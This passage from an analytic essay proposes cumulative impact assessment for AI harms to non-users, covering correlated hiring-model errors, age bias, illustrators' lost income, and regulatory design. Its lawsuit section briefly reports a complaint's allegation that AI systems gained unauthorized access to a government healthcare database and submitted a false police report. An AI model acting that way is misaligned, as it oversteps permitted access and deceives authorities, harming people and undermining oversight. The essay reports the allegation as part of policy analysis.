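In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to products from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of reviews, three programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative had error rates of 11.0, 15.1 and 18.1 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misjudged 0.3 percent of the reviews, but they misjudged 6.5 percent, about 22 times as many. Shared failures were more common than independence would predict in all eleven datasets.

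Improving a program did not necessarily fix the cases that its rivals also got wrong. Amazon's program improved on 303 of these reviews between 2020 and 2021, but both rivals had misjudged none of them. Across all the datasets, only about 10 percent of a program's improvements were on cases that the others had failed, although such cases made up 27 percent of the possible improvements.

Some of the overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for any system. People also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' judgments of skin images overlapped even more than those of AI models. However, the models' judgments overlapped more on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists' overlap did not depend on skin tone. An assessor should therefore compare AI with the human decisions it replaces, not with decisions that are fully independent of one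 another.

### Do language models reject the same people?

The problem may persist even though employers can now choose among hundreds of language models, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if different companies had made the models.

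The team then had 20 language models rate résumés against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, each applicant would have about a 0.3 percent chance (0.75^20) of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview. Some of them may simply have been poor candidates.

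*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose between two invented applicants for a job, 20 times per pair. The researchers counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1 percent of applicants would be shut out. The actual share was 5.6 percent with the raw models and 17.3 percent with the post-trained ones.

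Most of that increase seems to come from better judgment, because post-trained models give more weight to skills and experience and so agree more about who is qualified. But they also became less likely to choose older people. Eight of the ten models shifted this way, and the average shift was 3.6 percentage points. Applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were over 45 were shut out 20.1 percent of the time, compared with 14.5 percent for those who seemed to be 35 or younger.

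Human employers are biased too, but some more than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly has a reasonable chance elsewhere. She has fewer alternatives when most programs share a bias, even a small one. The ten models were fairly small and had public weights, and real employers seldom choose between just two people, so the exact percentages may not carry over to hiring.

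### Is it always worse if employers agree?

If there are 60 applicants and 30 jobs, 30 people will go without a job, whether or not the employers use the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated such a market and found that applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favored candidates received many offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send out many applications. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

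These are real advantages, but the measure of satisfaction covers only the applicants who were hired. An assessor of cumulative burdens would want to know about the other half, who got no job. If the same people are rejected in every round of hiring, they may be unemployed for years, whereas a more varied set of employers would spread the rejections across more people. Firms also did worse when they all used the same model than when they used different ones. Among the arrangements with language models, firms did best when each used a recent and accurate one, even though such models make similar mistakes.

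### Calculating the overlap

The same arithmetic works for burdens of different kinds. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 live downwind of a gas plant and 1,500 have lost work because of AI. Even if both totals are exact, the number who carry both burdens could be anywhere from 0 to 1,500. If the two were unrelated, it would be about 20 percent of 1,500, or 300. If a survey found 900, the overlap would be three times what chance would produce.

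Overlap matters most where one burden makes another more harmful, as violence seemed to do with air pollution in East Boston. But even when burdens only add up, an official deciding where to send help needs to know whether 3,500 people have one problem each, or 1,700 have one and another 900 have two.

The correlation that Han and colleagues found measures overlap across counties, so it cannot show that the same households carry both burdens. In hiring, each employer sees only its own rejections. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom studied correlations across models or the effects of several firms using the same one. Bone and colleagues propose that a central regulator run standard audits to show how similar different firms' biases are.

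A regulator could do this by sending the same invented résumés to many screening programs, without collecting anyone's personal data. It would be harder to find out whether the rejected applicants also live beside a gas plant or struggle with their electricity bills, because the regulator would need records linking people's addresses, bills and job applications. Many of the people it wanted to protect might reasonably object to anyone holding those records.

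## How would a cumulative assessment of AI work, and where does the comparison with pollution fail?

No government appears to have carried out a cumulative assessment of AI's effects on non-users, but researchers and officials in Europe have proposed parts of one, covering what to measure, which harms to count and how the public could object.

### Existing proposals

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) makes the closest comparison with pollution. It argues that AI systems the law treats as low-risk may together weaken people's attention, emotional control and independent judgment, much as small doses of lead turned out to harm children.

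Šucha would measure a person's exposure to AI along five dimensions: frequency, duration, intensity (how strongly a system shapes what the person sees or does), the number and variety of systems, and age at exposure. A teenager who spends hours a day with a personalized video feed, an AI companion and a homework assistant would score high on all five.

He then offers three models of how exposures combine. The additive and synergistic models are familiar from chemical mixtures. As an example of synergy, he suggests that personalized feeds and socializing through AI may together change how people form an identity more than either would alone. In the threshold model, effects stay negligible until total exposure reaches a critical level, then change sharply.

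The evidence is strongest for decisions that people hand over to machines. People who rely on GPS, for example, tend to have poorer spatial memory. Studies of attention mostly show small to moderate correlations. Šucha calls his predictions about whole populations speculative and lists findings that would weaken them, such as attention recovering fully when exposure ends.

Šucha proposes three governance mechanisms. Developers would extend their audits by mapping the other AI systems their users already encounter and estimating whether a new product could push people past a threshold. Governments would add tests of attention and emotional control to existing surveys, such as the PISA school assessments. Economists would put a monetary value on these abilities, as a 1997 study did when it valued the services of the world's ecosystems at $33 trillion a year. Šucha expects a value of several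 percent of world GDP but gives no calculation, and this is the least convincing of the three proposals. His timetable is more careful. It starts with a three-year pilot, and he accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens if exposure does not predict any differences between people.

The framework concerns users, so an illustrator who never opens an AI program has almost no exposure on Šucha's scale, even if she has lost half her income because her clients use AI.

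In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If police software misidentifies a man because he is Black, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone the software misidentifies. Societal harm falls on everyone, including people the software never scans, because they all have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha considers societal harm to be more than the sum of the individual harms.

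She gives three reasons why lawsuits by individuals do little to prevent societal harm. People often don't know that a system has harmed them or can't prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. And users may consent to a practice for their own benefit, which leaves third parties unprotected.

Smuha draws her remedies from European environmental law. She proposes mandatory impact assessments that the public can comment on, and an independent monitoring body like the European Environment Agency, which publishes data on the state of the environment. She also wants rights like those in the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that lets members of the public obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge them in court without proving personal injury. The first remedy is weak on its own, since NEPA required such assessments for decades and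 agencies could still approve harmful projects. The right to sue is therefore important to her plan.

Sweden's National Board of Trade, Kommerskollegium, built on her work in its 2026 analysis of collective risks. The analysis separates informational risks, such as the spread of misleading content, from cognitive risks, which affect how people interpret information, and behavioral risks, which come from designs that steer people's choices. It also distinguishes recommendation systems, which may divide the public by showing people different things, from chatbots, which may present contested claims to everyone as settled. The board acknowledges that researchers still dispute how large some of these effects are.

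It recommends that regulators apply the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk to these mechanisms and get better access to companies' data, but it proposes no new law. The board describes the risks as the cumulative result of millions of interactions between consumers and AI products. That description gives consumer regulators a reason to act, but it leaves out people harmed by AI products that someone else bought.

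### An assessment of illustrators who do not use AI

Suppose a British ministry wants to help freelance illustrators who don't use AI and commissions an assessment of the kind the National Academies recommend. In this example, any figure without a named source is an assumption.

**Boundaries.** The assessors include everyone in Britain who earned money from freelance illustration in 2022, when image generators became widely available, and who has not used AI in paid work since. They assume there are 1,000 such people. Starting from 2022 lets them include people who have since given up illustration, whom a survey of working illustrators would miss. They consider every major burden on the group, whether or not AI caused it.

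One illustrator's income fell from £20,000 in 2022 to £14,400 in 2026, after adjusting for inflation. To estimate how much of this £5,600 loss AI caused, the assessors need a baseline, which is what she would have earned without AI. One study found that image generators reduced earnings in design and image work on the website Upwork by about 9 percent, which would be £1,800 of her 2022 income. The study measured the effect of early image generators, so AI's share of her loss could be much larger.

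The right baseline depends on the decision. The whole £5,600 matters if the ministry wants to know whether she can pay her rent, but only the AI companies' share matters if it wants to charge them for the damage. That share could be anywhere from £1,800 to £5,600.

**Stressors.** In a 2026 survey of 549 British illustrators, 46 percent had lost work because a client chose AI, and more than half had seen their income fall (Corrêa de Brito, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, 2026). The illustrators also described tighter budgets and changed briefs, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* covers a report based on evidence from more than 10,000 British creators, who complained of canceled commissions and of companies copying their work without permission.

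The assessors also consider adding the large number of machine-made images that make an illustrator's work harder to find online. But these harm her mainly by reducing her commissions, so counting both the images and the lost commissions would count the same loss twice.

Lost commissions and lower fees both reduce income, so the assessors can combine them exactly. If the illustrator gets 20 percent fewer commissions and 10 percent lower fees, she earns 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of her former income. Her loss is 28 percent, slightly less than the 30 percent that simple addition would give.

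The effect on her life is harsher. Suppose she needs £15,000 a year for rent, food and other essentials. Losing the commissions alone would leave her with £16,000, and lower fees alone would leave her with £18,000. Both together would leave her with £14,400, which is £600 too little. Either loss alone is bearable, as each factory's soot was, but together they cause hardship.

**Protective resources.** If she also earned £3,000 from teaching, she could cover her costs. Creative Boom describes one illustrator who qualified as a teacher and another who took a full-time design job when commissions ran out. Many illustrators still earn a good income from children's publishing and print sales, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*. Avoiding AI can also be an advantage. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* reports that some illustrators and agencies thrived in 2025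 because buyers wanted visibly handmade work.

The Daily Cartoonist also reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in Britain and the United States but falling for part-timers. This suggests that part-timers are more vulnerable. But if badly paid full-timers had moved to part-time work, the full-time median would have risen without anyone earning more.

**Overlap.** If the survey's 46 percent applies to the group, 460 of the 1,000 have lost commissions. If 400 have had to accept lower fees, anywhere from 0 to 400 people could have both burdens. The number would be 184 if the two burdens were unrelated. The table assumes that 40 percent of those with both burdens have no other income, and that each of these people falls £600 short.

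| Overlap between the burdens | People with both | Of those, no other income | Yearly cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 184 | 74 | £44,400 |
| As found in an assumed survey | 300 | 120 | £72,000 |
| Complete | 400 | 160 | £96,000 |

The 46 percent may be too high. In its invitation to take part, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators welcomed illustrators whom AI had not affected, but it also told them it would use the data for campaigning. That purpose probably appeals most to people who have lost work.

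A survey of photographers shows how nonresponse could affect estimates of harm from AI. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), 600 of an association's estimated 3,000 members responded, and 58 percent of them had lost work. If the other members had lost work half as often, the share for all members would be about 35 percent. The respondents' incomes had also risen by 10 percent in a year, so losing work to AI does not always mean earning less. In Japan, 22 percent of about 300 visual creators said that generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

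Broader figures are just as hard to interpret. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) calculates that American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, but finds it extremely difficult to prove how many of those losses AI caused, partly because media companies are secretive about using it. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8 percent between September 2025 and April 2026. Adobe sells AI tools to these workers, and job postings don't cover freelance commissions, but the increase is a reason not to assume every part of the field is shrinking.

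The ministry could close the income gap for everyone in the table with £100,000 a year, however much the burdens overlap. It could pay according to need, without establishing what caused each person's loss. A charge on AI companies would be much harder to defend, because the estimate of their share varies by a factor of three.

Suppose the ministry can also fund a training program, but for only one of three groups. The assessors score each group from 0 to 10 on lost income, lost control over its work (for example, when AI imitates an artist's style) and vulnerability.

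| | Popular online artists | Newspaper illustrators | Recent graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Lost control | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Vulnerability | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Addition, equal weights | **6.5** | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Addition, income counts three times as much | 5.25 | **6.25** | 5.0 |
| Equal weights, multiplied by vulnerability ÷ 10 | 2.6 | 2.75 | **4.5** |

Each group ranks first under one of the three methods. Once the assessors multiply by vulnerability, the graduates stay first even if income counts three times as much, so the decision to multiply affects the ranking more than the weights do. As with CalEnviroScreen, there is a good reason to multiply but no evidence for the exact formula. The assessors should give the ministry all three rankings and let it choose one and explain why. A year later, they should survey the same 1,000 people again, including those who have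 left illustration.

### Is there a measurable dose?

AI has no unit that means the same thing everywhere, as a milligram of lead does. In Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen defends the comparison with environmental health but acknowledges that small changes can alter how safe a model is, whereas the physics of radiation stays the same. A more serious problem is that harm may not rise with exposure, as in the experiment on covert persuasion, where extra messages had no extra effect. An assessor would then gain little by measuring exposure.

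Environmental regulators have never had the certainty that this objection assumes. Suppose 10 units of a chemical make 100 people in 1,000 ill. If harm is proportional to dose, 1 unit makes 10 in 1,000 ill. If doses below 2 units are harmless, 1 unit makes nobody ill. Researchers often have data only for high doses, so regulators have to choose between models like these, and Bogen notes that the choice can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude. After years of disputes, a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report advised US agencies to state their assumptions and to separate the scientific estimate of a risk from the decision whether to accept it.

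This answer works well for AI harms that assessors can count, such as hours of checking or lost commissions, but poorly for trust or belief, where even the high-dose data are missing. Relying on assumptions also gives power to whoever sets them. Bogen cites a May 2025 order in which President Trump, without offering new evidence, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the proportional model for radiation.

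### Do the harms share an outcome?

A lost commission, a false article and diesel exhaust damage different things, so an assessor can't add them up the way EPA added up phthalates. She could add lost commissions to lower fees, but she would have to leave out almost every other harm.

Defenders of the comparison can rightly reply that cumulative impact assessment doesn't need a shared outcome, since an assessor can describe the burdens separately. Smuha suggests that even an abstract interest such as the rule of law can be broken into measurable parts, as it already is in existing indexes. But the assessment's result depends on value judgments, and the illustrators' rankings show how much. A composite score for AI would at best be as useful as CalEnviroScreen, and it would not estimate how many people AI harms.

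### Can assessors find the people exposed and the sources?

People whom AI displaces are scattered, unlike a factory's neighbors, but assessors can sometimes find them by occupation instead of location. Tax authorities could identify people who reported income from illustration in 2022, and arXiv and Wikipedia know who their moderators and administrators are. Readers of unreliable text are much harder to study because nearly everyone is exposed, which leaves no comparison group. Governments face a similar situation with greenhouse gases, and they limit the total without locating each victim, which they can do because they know how to measure emissions.

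The sources of AI harm are harder to identify than sources of pollution. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. One program retrieves his recent messages about deadlines, another classifies his case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response. The company ends up with a formal report on him, although he was only briefly stressed. Different organizations may run each part, and usually none of them can see the whole chain.

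Responsibility for lost work is spread even more widely. In London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, Ioannis Ioannou asks who would be responsible if AI led consulting firms to hire fewer beginners. It could be the company that built the tool, the firm that used it or the clients who wanted lower costs. He contrasts this with a factory that pollutes a river, where investigators can trace the harm to its source.

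Like the harms of AI, smog and farm runoff come from thousands of sources. AI is most like runoff, which is also the kind of pollution that budgets have controlled least well. Regulators could instead charge the few companies that make the most capable AI models, much as a government might tax fertilizer at the factory instead of measuring the runoff from every field. The charge would be easy to collect, but it would raise costs for hospitals as well as spammers, and it would miss people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers.

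### Can benefits be set against harms?

Ioannou regards carbon emissions as purely harmful, but the kind of AI system that helps a doctor diagnose a rare disease could also displace thousands of radiologists. A defender of the comparison could answer that factories also produce things people want, and that regulators have long weighed steel production and jobs against pollution.

Labor displacement still differs from pollution in that its harm can't be separated from its benefit. A steelworks can fit a filter and keep making steel, because its customers want the metal and not the smoke. But when a client saves money by using AI to make a picture, the saving comes from not paying an illustrator. Limiting the harm therefore also limits the benefit, so compensation generally suits labor displacement better than a budget does.

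Information pollution is more like smoke, because people can reduce it without giving up the benefits of AI. A reader who wants a clear summary gains nothing from fabricated references, and arXiv can slow a flood of submissions without banning AI from research. The comparison fits data centers even better, since operators can reduce exhaust without giving up the computing.

### Can measuring a burden stand in for consent?

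An illustrator learns that a company used her drawings to train an image generator. Her income has not changed, so an assessor who counts only lost earnings would find no harm, but she can still reasonably object that the company never asked her. An illustrator can also bear a heavy burden without being wronged, as when readers come to prefer another artist. Measuring a burden therefore can't settle whether anyone had the right to impose it.

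Measurement can even hide this question, as the law professor Kaminski explains in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt a technology and tries to make it safer, instead of asking whether they should use it at all. It seldom compensates the people who get hurt, and it can make political choices look technical. For example, an official who approves a system because its score is below a limit has judged the remaining harm acceptable, but may present that judgment as a calculation.

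Bogen cites the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who distinguishes "hazard", which experts calculate, from "outrage", which includes the public's sense of how the risk came about. Sandman thought regulators who ignored outrage would lose the public's trust even if their data were right. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, worried that the search for ever more precise measurements would become a permanent excuse for delay. But Bogen warns that misplaced outrage can take resources away from addressing harms with stronger evidence.

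Measurement is still useful to people who want a say, because consent means little without information about the risk. It can also show who should be included in a public hearing and whether a company is right that it is adding only a small burden. Individual agreement is impossible for most AI harms, so the realistic alternative is a collective decision in which the people who bear the burden have a voice. Smuha's proposed rights to information and participation would help give them that voice. People who are outvoted still won't have consented, which strengthens their claim to compensation.

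### Who would do the assessment?

Ioannou wants companies to act first. Before deploying AI, a firm would study its foreseeable effects on people, including on the hiring of junior staff over the next five years. It would then track the actual effects and set money aside for the damage, as banks do for loans that may go bad. Because many effects come from a whole industry, firms would also share measurements and audit one another.

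Setting money aside would give companies a financial reason to make honest forecasts, but someone else would have to check those forecasts, because a company that predicts less harm sets aside less money. Ioannou doesn't expect goodwill to be enough, and notes that environmental reporting developed under pressure from regulators.

The public body Smuha proposes, modeled on the European Environment Agency, is a better choice for burdens with many sources. It could combine tax records, surveys of moderators and air measurements, and publish the results, leaving legislators or ministries to decide what to do about them. The EPA's experience shows why the body should be independent of those decision-makers. Bogen reports that a senior official there told staff to stop using the agency's longstanding program for assessing chemicals and gave the job to its policy offices.

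No single authority could act on everything such a body found. A labor ministry can pay for training and an air regulator can limit turbines, but neither can tell a publisher to stop commissioning AI images.

### The lawsuit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

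The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI systems affected non-users by gaining unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitting a false report to Philadelphia police. It also quotes company leaders on the danger, including Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Prevention matters more if nobody could pay for the harm afterward.

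The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit is mainly about catastrophe and loss of control, not information pollution or labor displacement. But nuisance law can address harm that several parties cause together. In 1884 California's Supreme Court barred a gold mine from dumping debris into a river and rejected the defense that other mines were doing the same.

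The groups first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Public Citizen's *Diversion of Resources Enough for UCL Standing, Holds California Supreme Court* explains that since 2004, organizations have been able to use this law to sue only over injuries to themselves, not injuries to their members. In 2023, the California Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* that an organization can qualify if it has spent resources fighting the practice it is suing over. Although the four groups are suing on the public's behalf, they therefore say that they had to divert their own resources from other work.

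Proving the case will be harder, because much of the feared harm has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers had already urged caution about such suits. A judge may also doubt that a court, rather than legislators, should decide the future of an industry. The groups can answer that Congress has not acted and that the companies themselves describe the danger.

State governments can sue more directly on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. In October eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to users. They also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

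British illustrators would gain little from any of these cases. A Californian artists' association could try the nonprofits' route by showing what it had spent helping members whose clients switched to AI. Even if it won, the court could not compensate those members for lost commissions, because the Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages.
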